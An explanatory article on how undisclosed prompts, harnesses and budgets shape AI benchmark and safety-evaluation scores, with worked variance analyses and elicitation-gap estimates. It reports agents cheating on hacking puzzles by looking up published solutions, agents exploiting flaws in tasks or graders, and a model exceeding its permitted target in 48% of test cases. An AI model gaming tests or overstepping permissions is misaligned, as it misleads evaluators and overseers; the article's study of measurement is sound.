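# Undisclosed prompt and scaffold tuning in AI capability and safety evaluations

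## What a reported AI test score measures

Undisclosed prompt and scaffold tuning means adjusting the instructions and software around an AI model to change its test score, then publishing the score without describing the adjustments. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text or images and produces text. For longer tasks, it needs a program, called a harness or scaffold, that passes it the task, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and eventually ends the session. The design of this program affects how well the model does, but developers and leaderboards usually publish the result under the model's name alone.

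Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks have influenced AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how weak results on a 1987 speech benchmark helped cause a long slump in the field, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it. Today buyers use benchmark scores to compare products, and developers use related tests to judge how dangerous a model is and how often it misbehaves.

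Early tests of language models mostly posed a question and marked the answer, but even these can be run in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, an exam of 198 multiple-choice questions. The programs word the instructions differently, and their default "temperature", a setting for how much randomness enters the answers, ranges from 0 to 1. These differences now matter little on an exam this simple. Newer tests ask models to act as agents, working through many steps with tools. OpenAI wrote in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that the harness can determine whether a capability shows up at all in such tests.

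### One run, from task text to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problem reports from popular Python projects. An agent receives a report and a copy of the project, and must change the code to fix the problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial, the full record of the attempt a transcript, the final state of the files the outcome, and the logic that scores it a grader. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The documentation for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, reproduces part of the task's grader, which checks that the username field of a form has a maximum length of 254. The agent does not see that check.

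Someone has to write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the problem report. A sample configuration file from CooperBench, another testing program, has a very short one. It tells the model that it is a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer, and that each response must contain exactly one command. A template then adds a request to solve the issue, followed by the text of the report. Another team might write three pages, telling the model to reproduce the fault first and to run the project's own tests before it stops, and still report its score under the same benchmark name.

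The model keeps nothing from one step to the next. At every step the harness builds the context, which is all the text the model receives. It includes the system prompt, the task, and a selection of the commands and results so far. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model has no other access to the state of its work. A search through Django's code may return thousands of lines, and the harness's developer must decide whether the model gets all of them, the first hundred, or a summary. On a long run the context fills up, and the harness has to drop older material or condense it (engineers call condensing "compaction").

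Evaluators also choose which tools the model can use. It may have only a command line, or also a file editor, a code search, a web browser and helper agents that can do part of the job. The format of commands can vary too. EvalScope offers one format based on the function calls that most current models support, and a plain-text fallback for models that lack them. If a model writes a command that the harness cannot parse, the harness may return a message explaining the error and prompt the model again, or it may count the step as wasted. Evaluators must also decide how to handle failures that have nothing to do with the model. In an experiment on companies that host models, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. For the scores on its public site, it normally reruns until no errors remain.

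Every run also has limits on steps, time or cost. CooperBench's sample file stops the agent after 100 steps or at a cost limit of 1.0, while EvalScope by default allows 250 steps and 60 seconds per command. An agent that needs 140 steps to repair the Django form would fail under CooperBench's settings but pass under EvalScope's.

A reported score also depends on the number of attempts and how they are counted. Suppose an agent solves a task in 75% of independent trials, and the evaluators run three. The chance that all three succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds, pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An evaluator could truthfully report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same agent on the same task. In pass@3, the grader identifies the successful attempt. A harness can also produce several candidate repairs, choose one by running its own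 tests or having a model rank them, and submit only that one. The result then looks like a single attempt, although it used the computation of several.

The last component is the scoring rule. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. This is about as clear as such rules get, but evaluators still have to decide which tasks count. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. In other benchmarks, a second language model grades the answers or plays a customer, and the choice of that model can change the score.

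Researchers have begun to define the harness formally. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines it as three procedures: one selects what the model receives, one carries out the response and updates the state of the task, and one checks whether to stop. These repeat until the stopping condition is met, and the grader then scores the transcript from 0 to 1. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six parts, adding separate parts for stored files and for the checks that catch and repair errors. Both papers define an agent as a model together with a harness.

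### The score as B(M, H)

Zhang and colleagues write the result of such a run as B(M, H), the score of model M on benchmark B in harness H. The notation is useful well beyond their paper if H includes the prompts and the budget as well as the program. B then stands for the tasks and the scoring rule, M for the model at a given version and reasoning setting, and H for all the other choices in the Django example.

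A table that lists only models prints B(M₁, H₁) next to B(M₂, H₂) and leaves out H₁ and H₂. The gap between the two scores has two parts:

B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

Only the model changes in the first bracket, and only the harness in the second. A reader who has just the left-hand side cannot work out either. Some invented scores show how far this can mislead:

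| | Harness H₁ | Harness H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model M₁ | 60% | 50% |
| Model M₂ | 64% | 54% |

M₂ scores four points higher than M₁ in either harness. But if M₁'s developer publishes M₁'s 60% from H₁ alongside M₂'s 54% from H₂, M₁ appears to lead by six points. That lead is the ten points M₁ gains from being tested in H₁ instead of H₂, minus the four points by which M₂ is better.

The invented harnesses are simpler than real ones, since H₁ adds the same ten points to both models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested pairings of models and harnesses on several benchmarks and found that the ranking of harnesses varied from model to model. Zhang and colleagues give a plausible reason: a harness that makes the model verify its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. In that case, which model is better may depend on the harness.

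Misleading tables are common. In one week of September 2026, four developers announced new models and reported scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE of 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that the conditions behind these scores were only partly disclosed and sometimes materially different, although the scores look like four places on a leaderboard.

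Zhang and colleagues say that readers interpret such a score in at least three ways: as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a property of the agent that someone might deploy. They argue that only the last interpretation is well defined as it stands. The other two require separating M from H first.

### Ability, performance and propensity

B(M, H) measures what a model did under one setup. The model might have done better with a different prompt or a larger budget. A failed trial on the Django task could mean that the model lacked the skill, that it ran out of steps, that it refused, or that the task was faulty. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability, provided the model had not seen the answer in training and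 did not exploit a flaw in the grader. When a score is still rising with extra budget, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as performance under that harness and budget, and as a lower bound on capability.

The grader can also fail to credit an ability the model has shown. In one trial Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 was asked to handle a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the benchmark marked the trial as a failure.

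A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way under given conditions, whether or not it can behave otherwise. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The zero is a rate for that test's prompts, tools and tasks, and is no evidence that Astra is unable to go beyond its target. OpenAI's playbook sorts evaluations by kind of claim, but none of its kinds covers propensities. It sets them aside in a footnote as needing more work, partly because harnesses that support longer runs may also change which unintended behaviours appear.

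A score also depends on whether the test was run on a model or a product. A model is a trained network. A product adds a system prompt, a harness and safeguards, which are filters and monitors against misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A hacking test could therefore give quite different scores for the same model, and each would be correct for the product tested.

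Developers sometimes advertise the combined performance of a model and its harness. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra completed web-browsing tasks 1.9 times faster than the existing GPT-5.6 Sol service, and said the figure combined the new model's efficiency with an update to Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That figure is relevant to customers who will use both, but researchers cannot use it to determine how much the model itself improved. Some listings provide more detail. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the settings "Max, Default Fallback" next to the model's name and reports that an average task in its index took 44.1 minutes and cost $26.54.

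### The setup as a hidden variable

In an experiment, a hidden variable influences the result, goes unrecorded, and differs between the groups being compared. The setup around a model can meet all three conditions. The third does the most damage because developers know their own systems best, so the quality of the setup does not vary at random. If it did, the errors would fall in both directions, and a reader could average them out over many benchmarks.

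Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which they called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so they built a harness that clears the context entirely and passes written notes to a fresh session. They describe these resets as essential for that model. A rival company or university laboratory that did not know this and ran Sonnet 4.5 in a standard harness could easily have got a lower score on long tasks.

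Marie describes the resulting asymmetry in launch tables. The new model gets a fresh run with the newest harness, the highest reasoning setting and perhaps a long search for a good configuration. Its competitors may appear with older scores, scores from a lower setting, or scores measured by a third party. This can happen without bad faith, and copying a rival's published score can be fairer than rerunning the rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. The setup is sometimes at least partly disclosed. Google and Meta both published methodology pages for their September models that state where the competitors' numbers came from, but the tables themselves don't show this information.

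### Three incentives

Developers also have an interest in the results, which varies with the type of test. High capability scores help sell a model, so a developer gains from using a strong harness and a generous budget on capability tests. In the opening paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reports 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

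Developers have a commercial interest, by contrast, in low scores on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do things like attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. A high score can commit the developer to costly safeguards, restricted access or a later release. A bare harness, a small budget or a prompt that the model tends to refuse would all lower the score.

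Safety tests measure conduct, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it or follows its instructions. Good results reassure customers and regulators, and a system prompt that reminds the model of the rules may be enough to improve the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both safety tests and dangerous-capability tests, as such reports usually do. Leaving H unstated could therefore make a model look better in the launch table, and both less dangerous and better behaved in the safety report.

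An incentive is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive one. OpenAI's playbook calls avoidable under-elicitation (a test setup too weak to bring out what the model can do) a measurement failure. The incentives can also conflict, because skill at hacking is a danger to contain but also a reason for customers who defend networks to buy the model. OpenAI's announcement advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

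## How much harnesses and prompts change capability scores

The most direct way to measure the effect of a harness is a crossed comparison, in which researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Three crossed comparisons from 2026 found that switching harness changed a model's score by about 3 to 39 points, depending on the model, the tasks and the harnesses.

### Three models in three harnesses

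Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled to match the full benchmark's difficulty mix. They ran each of the nine pairings on every task twice, limiting every run to 50 steps and 120 seconds per step.

The "minimal" harness keeps every earlier step in the context, describes each tool at length and passes on raw error messages. The "improved" one condenses the context to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), retrieves earlier steps that look relevant, offers only the tools the task needs and retries failed tool calls. The "full" harness adds a self-check after each step, a detector for repeated actions, and the option of rolling back to an earlier state. These are the average percentages of tasks solved:

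| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

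Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes this comparison more precise. For the harness part, take the three column averages. They lie 4.9 points below, 0.1 below and 5.1 above the overall average of 58.1, and the mean of the squared distances is 16.7. The same calculation on the three row averages gives 0.6 for the model part. The variance of all nine scores is 19.0, which leaves 1.8 for the interaction, meaning the extent to which particular models do better or worse in particular harnesses than the averages predict:

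19.04 (total) = 16.67 (harness) + 0.56 (model) + 1.81 (interaction)

GLM-5.1 in the full harness is an example of interaction between model and harness. The row and column averages predict a score of 63.2, but it scored 65.5. For Kimi K2.6 in the same harness, they predict 62.2, but it scored 60.5.

By this calculation, the harness part is about 30 times the model part. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 7.8 to 1 because they compute the variance across harnesses for each model separately and then average the three results, which gives 18.48. One model's scores vary across harnesses partly because some harnesses are better in general and partly because some suit that model, so 18.48 is the harness part plus the interaction. Their figure for models, 2.37, also includes the interaction. The exact value of either ratio means little, because the model part is so close to zero that raising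 GPT-5.4's average by one point would more than double it.

The failures recorded in the logs help explain why the harness mattered. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then used up their 50 steps, lost important material as the context grew, or broke tests that had passed before. The full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before the model submitted its work. The full harness used about a quarter fewer tokens than the minimal one across the three models, but cost about 10% more.

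The experiment's design favoured a large harness effect in two ways. First, Zhang and colleagues chose these models because a public leaderboard gave them nearly equal coding scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the model part was likely to be small. They acknowledge this by limiting their thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength, and they do not claim that the 7.8 is universal. Second, they chose the harnesses, including a minimal one that lacks even basic retries. Leaving out that harness cuts the harness part from 16.7 to 6.7.

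The small number of tasks is a further weakness. With 100 tasks, a score near 58% has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate for tasks of this kind. Differences between pairings are more reliable, because every pairing faced the same tasks, but very small leads mean little. Each model comes first in one of the three harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals out of a possible nine. Three of those six, however, depend on a half-point lead, which amounts to one task in one of the two runs.

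### Ten models in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses that people already use for work, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode, Goose and Nanobot. It tested ten models in every harness on 274 workplace tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from job applicants. A program checks the finished files and gives partial credit for each completed part, but an agent that breaks a safety rule gets zero for the whole task.

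For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2. The same split of the variance can be applied to their published scores, with some surprising results:

| Scores included | Harness | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all nine | 16.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| The same without the minimal harness | 6.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
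| Harness-Bench, ten models and seven harnesses | 5.9 | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| The same without the two weakest models | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| The same, also without Nanobot | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Over the full Harness-Bench grid, differences between models explain more than four times as much of the variation in scores as differences between harnesses. Without the two weakest models, Qwen and Gemma-4-31B, the two contributions are about equal. Nanobot had the lowest score with six of the ten models, and without it the harness contribution almost disappears. So among eight fairly strong models and six harnesses, no harness was much better than the others on average. Particular pairings of model and harness still differed, although some of that is chance because each combination ran only once.

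Whether the model or the harness matters more therefore depends on how far apart the models are and how bad the worst harness is.

Qwen's collapse in Goose shows that a model can be poorly suited to a harness. Goose provides a command line and a tool for viewing images, but no tool for reading text files. In the 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called a nonexistent file-reading tool 68 times, while other models used the command line. OpenCode has a file-reading tool, and Qwen made no calls to missing tools there. The missing-tool calls in Goose affected only 33 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the main decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan it could carry out.

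Nanobot had a different fault. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its compaction replaced tool results with a notice before they reached the model. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of the same source code and didn't make its first edit until the 46th request.

None of the three OpenAI models in the study did best in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching harnesses to models improves scores. They chose a harness for each model using some of the tasks, then measured the benefit on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Many of the pairings that looked best on the first set of tasks were evidently not the best on the others.

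The benefit was larger, at 2.5 to 2.7 points, when only tasks completed in full counted. The scoring rule mattered even more for GLM-5.3. Its average score was only 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex (70.3 versus 68.6), but it completed 35.8% of tasks in full in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex.

### Questions that need research

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three harnesses with five models on this benchmark, after registering the design and predictions. The models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (in rising order of capability), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The plan was for each model to attempt each question three times with each harness, using 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, for a total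 of 6,255 attempts.

The first harness was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, the same model served as a planner, an actor with tools, and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

Two flaws complicate the results. ReAct kept its original tools, which included a web browser but no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a web search tool and an editor. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models also ended 314 attempts in an error, all of them in the two planning harnesses. Starace therefore reports the gap between each model's best and worst harness in two ways, here in percentage points:

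| | Level 1, errors counted as wrong | Level 1, errors left out | Level 2, errors counted as wrong | Level 2, errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The study's headline figure is a 28-point gap for Opus at Level 2, where it scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role harness. The gap falls to 14 points if the errors count as wrong answers. Excluding them probably also biases the comparison, because the fault tended to occur after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the context, so it was probably more common in long runs on difficult questions.

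Both figures also include the effect of ReAct's different tools. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of structure more clearly. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference between the two at either level. Haiku scored 20 to 26 points lower at Level 2 when it had to write the whole plan first, while Gemini scored 11 points higher.

Chance will produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores even when the harness has no effect. This could explain GPT-5.5's small gaps, since none of its score differences between pairs of harnesses was statistically significant.

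Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for the Anthropic models at Level 1, where the gap, with errors excluded, fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gap did not shrink in this way, at 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace offers two explanations but cannot decide between them. A strong model may have more ability that a poor harness can waste when the questions are hard, or the easier questions may leave strong models too little room to improve.

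Harness-Bench gives the original prediction more support. Models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Epoch AI likewise concluded that harnesses matter most for weaker models. Greater capability generally seems to reduce dependence on the harness, but the GAIA results suggest that this can't be assumed for a particular model on a difficult test.

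Scores in this study still depended more on the model than on the harness. With ReAct at Level 2, they ranged from 31% for Haiku to 76% for GPT-5.5, a wider spread than any single model had across harnesses.

### Other harness comparisons

Less complete comparisons show similar effects on other benchmarks. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It judged the choice of harness to be the largest single influence on the benchmark's scores.

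The gaps can be wider when one harness is built for the task and the other is not. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 attempts in total. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a specialised harness with a general-purpose one that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Zhang and colleagues report from the leaderboard's coding results that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in the specialised harness and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Those gaps show what a purpose-built coding harness adds, but they are weak evidence of how much scores would differ between two good coding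 harnesses.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that, on a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. They excluded the harness that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because its prompt contained examples from the test itself, which would have made results misleadingly good. They noticed this only after they had paid for the runs.

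*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison of two models, each run in two harnesses, on 146 problems in biological data analysis. In a basic harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.3%. In Claude Code they scored 48.1% and 45.1%, so Opus's lead fell from ten points to three. Opus reached 61.7% in a harness from LatchBio, the largest gain in the study, but LatchBio also wrote the benchmark, so it knew the problems well and had an interest in the result.

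Public leaderboards give a rougher picture. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%, with the lowest from Claude Code, the model developer's own harness. Different organisations built these harnesses, so the amount of tuning may also have differed.

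Estimates for the strongest models on SWE-bench Verified are smaller. Gorinova and colleagues cite practitioner reports of a 4 to 10 point difference between standard and custom harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5. They also cite work by Fan and colleagues in which switching models within one harness changed the share of solved tasks by a factor of two to three. On that evidence, a better harness cannot make up for a much weaker model.

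### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

A harness that raised every model's score by the same amount would distort absolute scores but not rankings. Ndzomga (2026), whose study Starace summarises, tested something close to this with 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of absolute scores got worse when the harness changed, but the rank order stayed stable.

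This can be reconciled with the six reversals that Zhang and colleagues found if reversals happen mainly between models close in ability. The Harness-Bench scores support that reading. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses and second in the other, and Qwen and Gemma took the bottom two places in six of the seven. The order in the middle changed a great deal, with GLM-5.3-Flash placing eighth of ten in Codex and first in Nanobot.

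The GAIA results follow a similar pattern. When errors were counted as wrong, the five models ranked in the same order at Level 2 in all three harnesses, except that Gemini overtook GPT-5.5 in one. When errors were left out, Opus was third in ReAct, more than 13 points behind both leaders, but first in the three-role harness.

Stable rankings over a wide range of models are therefore little help in choosing between the leading ones, which tend to have similar scores. Zhang and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, where the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

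### Prompts

Most of these experiments changed prompts and tools together. For example, Zhang and colleagues' improved harness had both shorter tool descriptions and better error handling. To isolate the effect of a prompt, researchers have to hold everything else fixed.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperature settings to check how much wording still matters on a simple exam. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. The exam has 198 questions, too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points, so there could still be a small effect.

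Instructions can matter more when they affect what an agent decides to do. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which found the right information but gave no answer because it was unsure the information was sufficient. One harness added a conflicting instruction to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then explained why they were not answering, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

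The largest controlled test of a single instruction is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which ran 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The agents had internet access, and solutions to the puzzles were online. The researchers kept the harness the same and varied only an instruction added to the system prompt. One version had no added instruction, a "standard" version told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and a "severe" version listed forbidden shortcuts and warned that using them would count as failure. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked the transcripts for cheating, such as looking up a published solution.

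| Added instruction | All passes | Passes without cheating | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

Adding the standard instruction barely changed the ordinary pass rate but raised the rate of honest solutions by ten points. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the instruction had no effect.

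Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instruction redirected effort towards real problem-solving. Part of the rise may simply come from models that had searched for published solutions to puzzles they could have solved unaided. Those passes counted as cheating under the first prompt, but the same models might solve the same puzzles honestly under the second. In that case, this part of the rise reflects ability the models already had, which the first prompt understated.

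Kouremetis and colleagues cite CTFusion, a benchmark of hacking contests, which measured only the ordinary pass rate and found that an instruction not to cheat reduced it by 29% in relative terms. One added instruction can thus raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on which passes the evaluator counts as valid.

### Noise from machines and services

A small score difference between two harnesses or prompts may have another cause. Agents depend on servers, software containers and outside services, all of which can fail or slow down. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, in which the pass rate varied with the random seed and the computing resources given to each container, even though the model and harness stayed the same. They add that Anthropic found similar noise in its own tests. In three of the benchmarks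 Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

The service that hosts a model can affect scores as much as the harness. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits and others returned empty or shortened answers. One did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same whether the evaluator asked for low, medium or high effort. The format of the connection can also change scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use.

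Scores also vary by chance. Kouremetis and colleagues estimated run-to-run variation from puzzles on which a model had not cheated under either of two prompts. The outcome changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. They concluded that two runs of the same model on a test of 23 puzzles could easily differ by four puzzles, or 17 percentage points. They therefore advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of that size or less for a single model, although the averages over all 22 models are more reliable. Zhang and colleagues found much less variation on their 100 coding tasks, where the two runs of each pairing never differed by more than one point. Harness-Bench has no repeated runs for estimating this variation, so a difference of one or two points between two of its harnesses could be chance.

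## The elicitation gap

The comparisons above measured how much scores differed between a few existing harnesses. Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder, because people who misuse it may build something better than any of those harnesses. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's strongest performance elicitation. It can involve better prompts, more tools, a redesigned harness, a larger budget or further training. The elicitation gap is how much that work raises the score.

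### Definition and the lower bound

Let H₀ be a default setup, and let S(e) be all the setups that evaluators can build and try with effort e, which might be two engineers for a week and $5,000 of computing. The elicitation gap is

G(M, e) = max B(M, H) − B(M, H₀)

where the maximum runs over every H in S(e). The number means little without e and H₀. A gap of 20 points could come from an excellent harness or from a default so bare that almost anything would improve on it. If evaluators also fine-tune the model, they change M itself, and the maximum then runs over the modified versions too. In practice they see only noisy scores, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gap, so careful evaluators tune on some tasks and measure on others.

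Let C(M) be the highest score any setup could produce within some generous limit on resources. By definition, B(M, H) ≤ C(M) for every H. If an agent solves 30% of a set of tasks, then C(M) is at least 30%, sampling error aside, but the inequality gives no upper bound on C(M). Evaluators can prove that a model is able to do a task by finding one setup in which it succeeds, but proving that it is unable would require ruling out every setup, including those nobody has invented yet.

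Failures are weak evidence even about the setup that produced them. An agent that succeeds in 26% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten straight failures do not rule out a 26% success rate.

The lower bound also depends on the successes being real. OpenAI describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own. METR first estimated a "time horizon" of about 13 hours, meaning it predicted that the agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

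To put an upper bound on C(M), evaluators have to assume a limit on how much further effort could add. If that limit is m points, then C(M) ≤ B(M, H) + m. Past elicitation gaps are the main evidence about how large m might be.

### METR's 2024 experiment

In 2024, METR made an early estimate of roughly how much further work could improve a model after a dangerous-capability test. It had advised developers to leave a safety margin in these tests because the developer might keep working on the model, or thieves might steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and improve it themselves.

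The researchers assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering GAIA questions. They first tested a version of GPT-4 that had completed its initial training on text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In a basic harness, with only a command line and Python, it succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30±6% in the same harness. OpenAI's further training, usually called post-training, therefore added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best harness.

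METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the harness by switching to OpenAI's function calls and adding tools for web browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. This agent scored 38±6%. The extra 8 points were not statistically significant, despite what METR called nontrivial effort.

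METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It is easier to make a model perform worse, and the same model scored noticeably lower with two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, than with METR's basic harness.

The estimates could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for GPT-4 without post-training, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimated gain from post-training too large. It also included some groups of tasks only after an agent had solved a few of them, which favours tasks of medium difficulty, where agents differ most. The estimated gains could also be too small, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and left out several obvious techniques. Few of the tasks resembled dangerous activities, and OpenAI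 may have trained its models less for such activities, which would leave more room for improvement.

### Later measurements

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap on SWE-bench Verified. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. It solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public harness known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

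Several differences probably explain why this gap is 29 points and METR's was 8. The top harnesses on a leaderboard often spend more computation on each problem, for example by making several attempts and choosing among them. Many also have prompts written for that benchmark, with separate stages for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. METR's engineers built their harness without using the test tasks, so their improvements had to carry over to unfamiliar problems. The 62.2% was also the best result from many competing teams, while METR was a single team.

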